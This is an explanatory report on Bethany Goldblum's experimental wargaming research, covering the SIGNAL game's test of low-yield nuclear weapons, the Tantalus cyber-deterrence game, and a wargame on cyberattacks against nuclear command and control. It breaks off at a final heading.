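# Bethany Goldblum's wargame research on AI, emerging technologies and nuclear crises

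## Why did Goldblum and her colleagues turn wargames into experiments?

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions and face their consequences. Armed forces have long used wargames to train officers and to think through wars that have not happened. Since the late 2010s, a group of researchers at UC Berkeley and two American nuclear weapons laboratories has used them to measure how a new weapon or technology affects the course of a crisis. Their method, experimental wargaming, is modeled on the controlled trial. People play the same conflict many times, with the new capability in some games and without it in others, and the researchers compare the two sets. Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear scientist at Berkeley, directed the project that began this work. Its experiments so far concern types of nuclear weapon and cyber threats. Goldblum has written that the method could help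 answer questions about artificial intelligence, but she has not yet used it to do so.

### Goldblum and the Project on Nuclear Gaming

Wargaming is a sideline for Goldblum. On the Hoover Institution's *Women of Wargaming* (2025) panel, she called nuclear science her "day job". She develops neutron detection systems, which help to verify that nuclear material is where it should be and serves peaceful purposes, and she measures the probabilities of nuclear reactions for use in models of nuclear systems. She took her doctorate at Berkeley in 2007, joined the University of Tennessee in 2010 and returned to Berkeley in 2012, according to the Krell Institute's *UC Berkeley Nuclear Scientist to Receive Corones Award* (2020). By 2020 she was executive director of the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, a federally funded group of seven universities and five national laboratories that trains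 nuclear specialists. She had also directed a boot camp on nuclear policy since 2013. By the time anyone asked her about wargames, she had spent years getting physicists and policy students to talk to one another.

In *The Game's Afoot*, a podcast episode from The Risk Calculus, Goldblum recalled that a colleague at the national laboratories called her as she was about to board a flight and asked her to join a wargaming proposal to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. She agreed, though she knew little about the subject, and learned that she was the project director when the funding arrived.

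Sandia National Laboratories dates the resulting Project on Nuclear Gaming to 2017–2019. Berkeley led the project with Sandia and Lawrence Livermore as partners, and Carnegie funded it. The principal investigator was Michael Nacht, a Berkeley professor of public policy and former assistant secretary of defense, and the co-investigators were Sheryl Hingorani of Sandia and Wes Spain of Livermore (Vu, 2019, *Bringing out the science of wargames*). Sandia supplied systems analysis and game technology, while Livermore supplied knowledge of weapons effects and international security and organised workshops (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2019, *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis*). Berkeley students, mentored by a Sandia engineer, wrote the online version of the project's three-player game, SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), and had a prototype in four months.

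Andrew Reddie, then a doctoral student in political science at Berkeley, became Goldblum's most frequent co-author. He later founded and now leads the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies military technology more broadly. The lab is a separate, younger institution, launched with $1.86 million from the charity Founders Pledge, but it involves some of the same people. Nacht was among its first faculty directors, and Goldblum, an associate professor of nuclear engineering by 2023, sits on its Faculty Advisory Board.

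### What a single game cannot show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so researchers have almost no data on how a new weapon would change a nuclear crisis. Older history is of limited help. Jason Reinhardt, a Sandia analyst on the project, said in Sandia Lab News' *Calling Gamers* that the Peloponnesian War probably has little to do with a twenty-first-century cyberattack, though people keep comparing the two.

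*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a weakness in each of the usual substitutes. Scholars have coded hundreds of past crises into datasets, but these contain no weapons that did not exist at the time. Mathematical models can include any weapon, but they rely on assumptions about how rational and well informed leaders are. Survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a scenario, use real people, though someone filling in a form may not feel much responsibility for a hypothetical war.

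Wargames put people under more pressure than a questionnaire does, and a single good one can be very useful. Condoleezza Rice told the Hoover audience about a 1989 exercise she took part in, which simulated a strike against the United States. On 11 September 2001, as national security adviser, she remembered from it that American and Russian forces might each go on alert in response to the other. She contacted Vladimir Putin, who told her that Russia was cancelling its exercises. But she could not have learned from one game how often such alerts escalate, or whether a new weapon would make them escalate more often.

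Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, argue that governments confuse these two uses. They accept games for teaching or exploring a problem, but object when analysts draw conclusions about cause and effect from a game that one group of people played once. Without a second game that leaves out the weapon being studied, nobody can tell whether the weapon, the scenario or the players' personalities produced the result. Even when organisers run a series, they often change the scenario between games, so the results can't be properly compared.

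They also object to how traditional games decide outcomes. A group of non-players, called the white cell, takes the players' orders, rules on what happens and sets up the next round. Its judgements therefore steer the game, in the worst case towards the answer a sponsor wants in order to justify a programme.

People who run such games have seen versions of both problems. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Hoover, described games at the Naval War College in which half a dozen experts ruled on what a cyberattack would do. When she reviewed their rulings, she found that they had all leaned in one direction, although nobody knew the answer. Stacie Pettyjohn, who led wargaming at the research organisation RAND, recalled a classified game in which the professional team playing the adversary put up a good show but never won. These are recollections from a panel and don't establish how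 common such problems are, but they suggest that the worry isn't confined to academics suspicious of the Pentagon.

### The wargame as a controlled trial

Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues made their proposal in *Next-generation wargames*, published in the journal *Science* in December 2018. They observed that cheap game-development software and cloud computing had made mass play possible, and that researchers could now collect large sets of human decisions and analyse them statistically. Reddie told Vu in 2019 that four or five teams around the world were working on experimental wargames. Berkeley's distinctive contribution was the online game, which could potentially be played thousands of times.

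Goldblum and Reddie use hypersonic weapons to explain the design. These are fast, manoeuvrable missiles that some analysts think make the world less stable. To test the idea, the researchers write one scenario of conflict among several countries. Players have these weapons in the treatment games but not in the control games, and everything else stays the same. The researchers run each version many times and compare how often someone strikes first with a nuclear weapon. The same article proposes this test for decision support algorithms, software that analyses information or recommends options to a human who decides.

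Players are assigned at random to a version of the game. If military officers played the games with hypersonic weapons and students played the others, a difference in results might come from the players rather than the weapons. Random assignment spreads caution, aggression and experience across both versions, more evenly as the number of games grows. In SIGNAL's board-game sessions, staff taught the rules, let people practice without recording the results, and then randomly assigned them to a version and to opponents.

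Researchers need to repeat a wargame because people facing the same situation make different choices. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that players would use nuclear weapons in 30 per cent of games without hypersonic weapons and in 40 per cent of games with them. A researcher who runs one game of each version has a 54 per cent chance of seeing the same outcome in both and a 28 per cent chance of seeing nuclear use only in the hypersonic game. There is also an 18 per cent chance of seeing it only in the other game, which would suggest that hypersonic weapons make nuclear use less likely. Detecting the ten-point difference would take about 350 games of each version by the usual standards, which allow a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and require an 80 per cent chance of catching a real effect. With three players per game, the researcher would have to fill about 2,100 places.

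This arithmetic explains the move online. Four board-game events between December 2018 and May 2019 produced 50 games. The online version, which opened to the public in May 2019, had produced more than 375 by the time Lakkaraju and Reddie presented the project later that year. It also kept better records. In the board game, players wrote down their own moves while a rapporteur watched, and much of the talk went unrecorded. The online game logged every move and chat message, including threats that a player prepared and then withdrew.

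In SIGNAL, fixed rules replace the white cell, so no referee has to decide who wins an exchange. Every action has a stated cost and effect, and some also depend on chance, as with a roll of dice. Letchford and colleagues also left any judgement about whether nuclear use is wrong out of the rules. A built-in penalty would have discouraged the behaviour they were studying, so any punishment had to come from the other players.

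Goldblum conceded at the Hoover panel that a designer who cannot call on referees must write assumptions about how a technology works into the rules in advance, and that these assumptions can influence what players decide. The designer in effect makes the judgements that the white cell would otherwise make during play. This is less of a problem because the same judgements apply to every game and outsiders can read them, which is why the team published SIGNAL's manual. Schneider makes the assumption part of the experiment by running one set of games in which a cyber capability works as well as it possibly could, another in which it fails completely, and a third in between.

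Goldblum also said on the podcast that the game need not reproduce a real war in full, because the researchers measure only the change between two otherwise identical games. Anything artificial about the game is present in both versions. This is right as long as the artificial element affects both versions equally, and it may not. If players treat nuclear weapons as ordinary game pieces, they may use them freely in both versions, and a difference that would matter greatly to a frightened president would not show up in the data.

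### The wargamer's trilemma

Designers therefore have to decide how much reality a game needs, and the team came to think that no answer is fully satisfactory. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) call this difficulty the wargamer's trilemma. A designer wants analytical utility (the game yields data that answer the research question), contextual realism (it resembles the world) and player engagement (people care what happens), but increasing one tends to reduce another.

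SIGNAL's designers soon faced the conflict between realism and analysis. The countries on the game's map were fictional and unlabelled, yet players treated the large one at the top as "Russia" and the region to its west as "Europe". They were bringing their ideas about Russian behaviour into a game meant to test the effect of weapons. So the designers redrew the map to resemble no real place and avoided a red country, which players might have taken for the enemy. These changes made the experiment cleaner but its results less useful to anyone with a practical interest in them, such as a defence ministry that wants to know about Russia, because the data now concern fictional countries called Orange, Green and Purple.

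Realism can also bore people. A player who runs a country does not want to choose her soldiers' rations and lay out their camps. Bored players make careless moves, which researchers can't tell apart from considered ones in the data. The remaining tension is between engagement and analysis. A game with only the decision being studied would be statistically ideal, but nobody would want to play it. Players enjoy having many options, yet each added option spreads their choices more thinly, so the researchers need to run more games.

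### The dispute over expert players

Filling 2,100 seats means admitting people who have never worked in national security, and experienced wargamers objected to this. *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019) responded to the Science article three months after it appeared, and the Berkeley–Sandia team replied in the same journal. Schneider remembers the exchange as an argument about the role of expertise in the sample of players. Pettyjohn, one of the RAND signatories, restated at the Hoover panel what she called her consistent position, that a game needs either expert players or a design in which non-experts can make smart decisions. If she were asked to invent tactics against submarines, she said, she would have some dumb ideas, and an observer would learn only that she knows little about submarines.

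Her condition is that players make informed decisions, and their rank or profession matters only indirectly. She has built games for beginners, and one for members of Congress, that give players a menu of options, though she admits that the menu restricts them and adds bias. SIGNAL is a game of this kind, with a short rulebook and practice rounds, and its players could well make informed decisions about Orange and Purple. But practice rounds cannot show whether officials would make similar decisions in a real crisis, which is a question of external validity.

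Goldblum regards the effect of players' expertise as something to measure. SIGNAL's online players ranged from undergraduates to staff of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, and the game recorded their backgrounds. She reported no statistically significant difference between players with national security experience and those without, but added that there were too few data to settle the question. One hint of a difference was that players who rated their own knowledge of national security highly were more likely to choose low-yield nuclear weapons instead of high-yield ones. She also noticed that some students cheerfully threatened to nuke each other, while the professionals tried to behave as they would in a war.

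Restricting the game to experts would create a different problem. Pettyjohn finds it hard to get anyone to use a nuclear weapon in a wargame, and usually has to write the event into the script. Researchers can use a scripted launch to study what leaders do next, but not what makes a launch more likely. According to *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023), the Project on Nuclear Gaming avoided relying on one group by offering three formats: a seminar-style game for elite players, a board game for knowledgeable ones and an online game for anybody. But because the format changes along with the players, a difference in results could come from either.

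A clean test would run both versions of the same game with experts and with non-experts, then compare how much the new weapon changes each group's behaviour. On the invented figures above, detecting a ten-point gap between the two groups' responses would take about 700 expert games of each version, or more than 4,000 seats for professionals.

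## Did low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely in the SIGNAL game?

Whether low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely had become a political question by the time people were playing SIGNAL. In 2018, the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review announced the W76-2, a low-yield warhead for submarine-launched missiles. "Low" is relative, since both of the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 would now count as tactical weapons, according to Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*.

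Supporters argued that the low-yield warhead would make nuclear war less likely. They reasoned that an adversary might doubt that the United States would destroy whole cities in response to one small nuclear strike, but could believe that it would respond with a small strike of its own. Opponents feared that leaders would be more willing to use a weapon that killed fewer civilians. Vipin Narang, a political scientist, added that an adversary who detected a missile in flight could not tell which warhead it carried, and might respond as if it were a full-scale attack. Austin Long disagreed with Narang, but neither had any data.

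Near the end of the first Trump administration, Strategic Command ran a wargame against Russia with Defense Secretary Mark Esper among the players, then announced publicly that the game had shown a need for tactical nuclear weapons. Schneider, who described the game on the Hoover Institution panel, found the publicity very unusual and thought it might have been meant to influence the debate. It was a single game, with nothing to compare it to.

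### The rules and the players

In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) compared 209 control games with 216 treatment games. Of the three fictional countries, Green and Purple had nuclear weapons. Orange had none, but received extra resources and a bonus point to compensate. Green and Purple had high-yield weapons in all the games and tailored ones only in the treatment games.

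According to the *SIGNAL Game Manual* (Armenta, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2020), the map consists of hexagonal cells, or hexes, and each country starts with 37 to 44 of them. A high-yield weapon destroys six hexes for the rest of the game, while a precise low-yield weapon destroys one. An electromagnetic-pulse weapon disables the infrastructure on a hex for one round.

A game lasts five rounds of three phases each. In the signalling phase, players negotiate, place up to twelve tokens on hexes where they may act, and lay up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether its owner is preparing to build, attack conventionally or use a nuclear weapon, but not the exact action. Players can bluff with tokens, but each card costs money even if its owner never plays it. In the action phase, players take turns in random order to carry out their prepared actions or hold back.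 In the upkeep phase, they collect income, check that they can feed their population and update the scores.

The winner is the player who does better than the other two at building infrastructure, holding resources and keeping home territory. Players can pursue all three goals without fighting. A nuclear strike costs about as much as a conventional one. Letchford and colleagues gave players a conventional substitute for almost everything a nuclear weapon does, but not for permanently destroying a hex.

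Green and Purple always had the same arsenal, so the experiment did not test part of the W76-2 dispute. Matthew Kroenig, a supporter of low-yield weapons, had argued that withdrawing them from Europe left Russia with options that a matching capability might limit. Testing that would require comparing games in which only one side has low-yield weapons with games in which both do. Reddie and Goldblum compared games in which neither side had them with games in which both did. The experiment also tested Narang's worry only partly. A player can see that a rival has prepared a nuclear card but not which kind. The rival reveals the kind when playing the card, and the effect is immediate, so nobody has to decide what to do about a missile still in the air.

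Players came from mailing lists, campus events, a Berkeley laboratory for social science experiments and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that paid participants produced most of the recorded sessions, while about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public. Reddie and Goldblum kept a game only if it lasted at least three full rounds, nobody left, and all the players answered questions about their background.

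### What happened in 425 games

All the counts in the table are derived from regression coefficients that Reddie and Goldblum published. Their model reports the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For nuclear use in the control games, the figure is 0.981. That corresponds to odds of 2.67 to 1, or a probability of 72.7 per cent, which is 152 games out of 209. Tailored weapons add 0.021 to this figure, raising the probability to 73.1 per cent, or 158 games out of 216.

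| Outcome | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (72.7%) | 158 of 216 (73.1%) | +0.4 (−8 to +9) |
| Game: nuclear use before the final round | 127 of 209 (60.8%) | 142 of 216 (65.7%) | +5.0 (−4 to +14) |
| Game: high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71.3%) | 149 of 216 (69.0%) | −2.3 (−11 to +6) |
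| Survey: recommended nuclear use | 34 of 104 (32.7%) | 67 of 104 (64.4%) | +31.7 (+19 to +45) |
| Survey: recommended high-yield use | 34 of 104 (32.7%) | 21 of 104 (20.2%) | −12.5 (−24 to −1) |
| Survey: ranked nuclear use first | 9 of 104 (8.7%) | 16 of 104 (15.4%) | +6.7 (−2 to +16) |

The main difference amounts to about one game, but the interval around it is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. With this many games, the researchers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase of about 11 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a five-point increase, they would have needed about 1,150 games of each version, more than five times as many as they had.

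Popular Science reported that low-yield weapons increased the likelihood of nuclear conflict by 2 per cent. Goldblum told the magazine that the error was "plus or minus 20 percent" and that the team needed more data. The 2 per cent is the increase in the odds, and her margin is roughly one standard error. The 95 per cent interval runs from odds a third lower to odds 57 per cent higher.

Reddie and Goldblum also ran the analysis by player, with 850 nuclear-armed players instead of 425 games, but this does not test the result a second time. The coefficients for nuclear use are the same to three decimal places, and the log likelihood, a measure of fit that grows with the amount of data, is exactly twice as large, as it would be if every game were counted twice. Their model of who used nuclear weapons first also adds no evidence about the effect of tailored weapons, because every game that goes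 nuclear has one first user. The counts it implies are again 152 and 158.

Leaving out the final round widens the gap to five points, though chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The gap widens because players waited until the last round to go nuclear in 25 control games but in only 16 treatment games. Players know that the fifth round is the last, so they can strike then without fear of retaliation. The designers accepted this because board-game events had to fit a time slot, but Tantalus, a later game, has a random length.

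Reinhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern in a preliminary analysis of timing. Among games with any conflict, those with tailored weapons generally escalated faster, while those with only traditional ones stayed non-nuclear for longer. They analysed essentially the same games, so this is not independent support. Still, tailored weapons might lead to earlier nuclear use without making it much more common by the end of the game. A new experiment could test this by recording the round of the first nuclear strike.

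### Why the survey gave a different answer

As a check on the game, the researchers tested the same question in a survey experiment with 208 people. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional state through a worsening crisis. A rival planned a military base in a neighbouring country, then an unidentified attacker launched a cyberattack, and finally the state faced a nuclear threat. For half the respondents, both the state and its rival had only high-yield nuclear weapons. For the other half, both also had tailored weapons.

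Respondents were much more likely to recommend nuclear use when they had tailored weapons. About 34 of 104 recommended it without them, and 67 of 104 did so with them. The odds rose 3.7-fold, from 34:70 to 67:37, but the probability only doubled. Reddie and Goldblum write that respondents with tailored weapons were about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons, which blurs the difference between odds and probability. Their text also gives the coefficient as 1.136, while their table gives 1.316. The table must be right, because only its figure produces a whole number of respondents.

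The disagreement between the game and the survey is too large to be due to chance. If tailored weapons had multiplied the odds of nuclear use in the game by 3.7, players would have used nuclear weapons in about 91 per cent of the treatment games. At the Hoover panel, Goldblum pointed to immersion, the usual argument for games over surveys. Reddie made this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), saying that people filling in a survey have "no skin in the game".

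The survey and the game may also have produced different results because they offered people different choices. Survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options to pick from, while the control group had one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people who ranked nuclear use first, the numbers in the two groups fell to 9 and 16, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. A SIGNAL player pays for each card and can prepare only eight, which is closer to choosing a favourite than to recommending every acceptable option. Much of the survey's effect may come from people who were willing to recommend a small nuclear weapon but preferred other options.

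### Which weapons people chose

Low-yield weapons could also replace high-yield ones, which would make a nuclear war less destructive even if it were no less likely. This happened to some extent in the survey, where recommendations of high-yield weapons fell from 34 to 21. But 46 people recommended tailored weapons and no high-yield ones. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 13 of those 46 would have recommended a high-yield weapon if tailored weapons had not been available, and about 33 would not have recommended nuclear use at all.

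The game produced little sign that players substituted tailored weapons for high-yield ones. High-yield use was only two points lower in the treatment games, and players used tailored weapons without any high-yield ones in about nine games out of 216. Electromagnetic-pulse weapons made up less than 4 per cent of all nuclear use, so the results are mainly about low-yield weapons. The measure is crude, because a game in which players replaced most of their high-yield strikes with low-yield ones would still count as a high-yield game. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Control players had only high-yield weapons, so all 152 control games with nuclear use should have involved high-yield use, but the coefficients imply 149. This three-game discrepancy does not change the conclusion, although it is larger than the main effect.

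Goldblum recalled at the Hoover Institution that women, like the self-rated experts, were more likely to substitute low-yield weapons for high-yield ones. The article's main tables instead show lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, by about 28 per cent for women and about 26 per cent for players who reported knowledge of national security. Only the result for women was significant at the 5 per cent level, and it conflicts with earlier surveys by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, which found women as hawkish as men.

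Neither characteristic had a significant association with high-yield use. National security work experience did, with more high-yield use in games that had more such players, while games with more right-leaning players saw less. Goldblum may have been referring to a comparison of the weapons players chose when they had both low-yield and high-yield ones, which the main tables do not include. Reddie and Goldblum estimated about thirty demographic coefficients in their fullest models, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The findings on gender and expertise are therefore hypotheses to test in another experiment.

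### How the team described the result

In their journal article, published online in October 2022, Reddie and Goldblum wrote that the game and survey together gave "limited support" to the idea that tailored weapons make nuclear use more likely. They also claimed that both methods supported substitution, although only the survey result was significant. In a March 2023 piece for a policy audience, they said they had used the SIGNAL platform and found "some support" for both ideas. They did not mention the survey, so a reader would naturally assume that the support came from the game.

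Their Sandia colleagues were more careful. Reinhardt and colleagues reported no statistically significant difference in nuclear use, as did Lakkaraju (2023) in *Experimental Wargaming and Simulations*. Goldblum described the game result the same way in 2025 and explained that the survey had found an increase. That is the most accurate of the team's summaries, as long as readers don't take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Reinhardt and colleagues suggest that having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than what kind they are. That would explain why low-yield weapons had no effect, if they had none, but 425 games are too few to show that the effect is zero.

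### Would leaders play like this?

Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games, whereas Pettyjohn usually has to script nuclear use in her own wargames. Teams playing Russia or China tell her they would never use a nuclear weapon, though experts on North Korea are a little more willing. She was shocked when experts playing China used one in a game she ran for the television programme *Meet the Press*.

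Schneider's players are usually experts who represent real countries and decide in groups, while SIGNAL's players decide alone, often without knowing who their opponents are. Groups may restrain people. After her games, Schneider asked participants whether they would have acted differently alone, and many of the men who said yes had wanted to be more aggressive or to use nuclear weapons before the group talked them down. Reddie and Goldblum say future experiments should test team decisions.

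The rate of nuclear use is also higher because a game counts if either nuclear player fires one weapon in any round. Letchford and colleagues saw some people ignore the goals, provoke others for fun or use nuclear weapons at random. Such players will cause nuclear use in either version of the game, which brings the two rates closer together and can hide an effect on people who play seriously.

Comparing two versions of the game does not cancel out its artificiality, because the artificiality directly affects what Goldblum wanted to measure. People worry about low-yield weapons because a leader unwilling to destroy a city might accept a smaller strike. To a SIGNAL player, a city is only income and points, so players may not feel the reluctance that a smaller weapon would reduce.

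Only immersion in the game could make players reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and it is doubtful that it does. The students Goldblum remembers cheerfully threatening to nuke each other were absorbed in winning a game. She suspected that they also worried less than the professionals about what others might think of their actions, though she had not analysed the difference.

Emma Barrosa, a Stanford undergraduate, has used the online version of SIGNAL for an honours thesis that, according to the Hoover Institution, tests how private and public settings influence players. She told some of her 18 groups that nothing would leave the room, and filmed the others as if for television. In the initial results she presented at the March 2025 panel, the use of tactical nuclear weapons did not differ between the two settings. In their discussions, however, players in private were somewhat less cooperative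 than those on camera and more willing to bomb someone without warning. If she divided the groups evenly, she had only nine in each setting, and would probably have missed any difference in nuclear use smaller than about 50 percentage points.

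## What do the games show about cyber operations between nuclear-armed rivals?

A country that wants to deter an attack has to tell the attacker how it would respond. If it would respond with missiles, it can say so fairly safely, because a rival who has watched a missile test still can't stop the missile. But cyber weapons usually depend on a flaw in the rival's systems, which the rival can repair if it learns about it. At the Hoover Institution in March 2025, Goldblum said that a cyber threat has to reveal something to deter anyone, but that revealing too much lets the adversary counter the weapon. She called this a trade-off between communication and capability. She said she had worked on a game about it with Sandia but could not yet discuss the results.

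Sandia led the three-year project behind the game, Tantalus, and paid for it from its own research funds. Kiran Lakkaraju of Sandia was principal investigator, and the University of Illinois and Purdue also took part. *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting* (Letchford, Booth and colleagues, 2021) lists Goldblum as an external collaborator. She also advised Gabriel Kelvin, a Berkeley undergraduate on the design team, who described the game in a 2022 poster, the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium's *Understanding Deterrence in Cyber Space*. Ruby Booth of Sandia and Andrew Reddie wrote the July 2026 article that announced the main results, and Goldblum was not a co-author.

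### How Tantalus records a successful threat

Successful deterrence leaves almost no evidence. If Purple threatens Green and Green doesn't attack, an outsider can't tell whether the threat worked or Green never meant to attack. Booth and Reddie (2026) explain in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that the team dealt with this problem by having players choose an action and letting rivals make threats before it was carried out.

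Each of three players leads a country with scores for mining, manufacturing and infrastructure. Players earn victory points for achievements such as having the highest score in a sector, and anyone with three points wins, so a game can have several winners or none. Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* describes four phases in each round. In the planning phase, players choose whether to invest, steal state secrets, or attack by conventional ("kinetic"), cyber or nuclear means. In the threats phase, they can pay to warn a rival against a particular action. In the revision phase, players may change any plan that would defy a threat. They then carry out their plans in the execution phase.

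In an invented example, Orange has a manufacturing score of 16 and Green has 15. Green plans a conventional attack on Orange's factories, which would put him in the lead. Orange can't see the plan, but she can see that the scores are close, so she pays to send a threat that she will answer any attack on her manufacturing with a nuclear strike. Because the threat matches Green's plan, he gets a chance to reconsider. A nuclear strike would lower all three of his scores and permanently reduce the maximum for one of them. Orange would also pay less than usual to launch it, since the rules of *Tantalus* give a discount to players who retaliate after a rival ignores their threat. Green decides to invest in his own factories instead. The other players see only a peaceful round, but the researchers have a record of the planned attack, the threat and the change of mind.

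Booth and Reddie write that they could therefore observe what players would have done without threats. This is nearly right. However, players know they will get a chance to revise, so they may plan more boldly than they would if their first choice were final, which would make threats look more effective than they are. Threats also stay active in later rounds, so Green might not even plan an attack that Orange had warned him against earlier. The revision phase would not show that deterrence had worked, which would make threats look less effective than they are.

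The game lasts between 12 and 18 rounds, and players don't know how many they will get. Some SIGNAL players knew which round would be the last and saved their nuclear strikes for it. A known ending would do more harm in a game about deterrence. Nobody can be punished for an attack in the last round, so players could conclude that restraint in the round before it brings no benefit, and then apply the same reasoning to each earlier round, which game theorists call backward induction. If all seven lengths are equally likely, a player who attacks in round 12 has a six-in-seven chance of facing another round in which the victim can retaliate.

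Letchford and colleagues had a similar reason for including a third player. In a two-player contest where one side's loss is the other's gain, each player wants to hurt the other whatever the other does, so neither can believably promise to hold back in return for good behaviour. They also planned to leave out chat, so that players could not make informal threats outside the system that recorded them.

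### What 394 games showed about cyber deterrence

Booth and Reddie's results come from 394 games with 1,090 players. The SIGNAL analysis used slightly more games, but each Tantalus game yields many observations instead of a single outcome. At an average of 15 rounds, the Tantalus games would have produced nearly 18,000 planned actions, although choices by the same player are not independent of one another. Booth and Reddie report the direction of each result but give no percentages or effect sizes, and the team does not seem to have published a paper with the underlying analysis, so readers cannot tell how large or certain the results are.

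"Cyber deterrence" can mean using a cyber threat to deter any kind of attack, or using any kind of threat to deter a cyberattack. On the first, Booth and Reddie found that cyber threats were less likely than nuclear threats to make players revise their plans. They infer that players see cyber threats differently, for reasons other than doubt about the threatener's capability. A simpler explanation is that the rules make a nuclear strike much worse for the victim. It damages all three scores, while a cyberattack has no lasting effect on what the victim can rebuild. Comparing cyber with conventional threats would be more informative, because the designers tried to make those two roughly equal in strength. The original research plan included that comparison, but the 2026 article does not report it.

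On the second meaning, Booth and Reddie found that players who planned a cyberattack were as likely to back down when threatened as players who planned a conventional one. Many specialists doubt that threats can deter cyber operations at all, partly because victims struggle to prove who attacked them. Tantalus includes a version of that difficulty by keeping cyberattackers anonymous for two rounds, so the result is evidence against the sceptics. The strength of that evidence depends on the missing numbers, because "just as likely" could describe two nearly identical rates or a moderate difference that the data were too noisy to confirm.

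Players also threatened far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack than when they faced a possible conventional one. Booth and Reddie think that players had resigned themselves to cyber operations, and conclude that governments are probably neglecting a tool that works. But players chose when to make threats. If they threatened cyberattackers only when they expected to succeed, more frequent threats would succeed less often. They may also have had good reason to hold back, since threats use up resources, players can make only two per round, and delayed attribution makes it harder to punish a cyberattacker promptly. The researchers would have to assign some threats at random to find out whether making more of them would help.

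Booth and Reddie cite the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy as an example of the same resignation. In the sentence they quote, the Pentagon says that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation "render little deterrent effect on their own". That claim is about using cyber weapons to deter, and it fits Booth and Reddie's finding that cyber threats are relatively weak. It doesn't imply that other threats can't deter cyberattacks.

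The published results do not address the trade-off that Goldblum described, even though it was the project's main research question. Letchford and colleagues planned to vary how much a threat revealed. In some games, players could threaten only to respond with "cyber capabilities"; in others, they would have to name a ransomware attack on the rival's economy. If the trade-off matters, players should make specific threats less often, and those threats should fail more often. The designers expected this because the rival might defend against the announced weapon, which they called muting, or copy it, which they called mirroring. But players had little to copy, because they all had every capability from the start.

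The only hint of an answer comes from February 2023, when Reddie and colleagues, including Goldblum, wrote that the risk of revealing a cyber capability may make people less likely to threaten. They called the result preliminary. Reinhardt and colleagues reported that same month that testers were still trying out Tantalus, so the result probably came from the project's surveys or early trials.

### When a cyberattack could disable nuclear weapons

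Players in Tantalus can launch nuclear strikes, but they cannot use a cyberattack to stop a rival from launching one. Much of the writing on cyber operations and nuclear war is about attacks that could do this. If hackers could disable a country's nuclear command and control (the systems and procedures through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons), its leaders might fire first for fear of losing the ability to fire at all. This matters in practice because the United States began a programme in 2017, costing more than $77 billion, to replace old analogue equipment in these systems with digital technology.

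In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this fear with the International Crisis War Game. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, and about one in six described themselves as nuclear experts. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, Other State. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

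The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyber exploit, a means of breaking into Other State's nuclear command and control. Another had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State could break into theirs. The third had both, and the fourth had neither. The researchers told teams with an exploit or a vulnerability that the attack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams then wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen types of action, and each player filled in a survey.

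| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used exploit, first crisis | Used exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. About ten teams (9 per cent) did in the second, and all of them had an exploit. If about half the teams had an exploit and exploits made no difference, the probability that all of these teams would have one is less than 1 in 500. The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is about three teams, and with fewer than 60 teams on each side, chance could also explain the higher rate of nuclear alert among teams with exploits in the first crisis.

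The games therefore gave little support to the fear that vulnerable countries would rush to strike first. In the vulnerability-only group, 60 per cent of players in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. This kind of restraint is uncomfortable because it depends on leaders believing that they may be unable to retaliate.

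Schneider and colleagues worried more about another effect of vulnerability. To make sure they could still retaliate, many teams planned to automate the launch of nuclear weapons or give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch them. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a successful attack on its command systems, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Such arrangements reduce the pressure to fire first but increase the danger of a launch by accident or misunderstanding.

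### Were the players overconfident?

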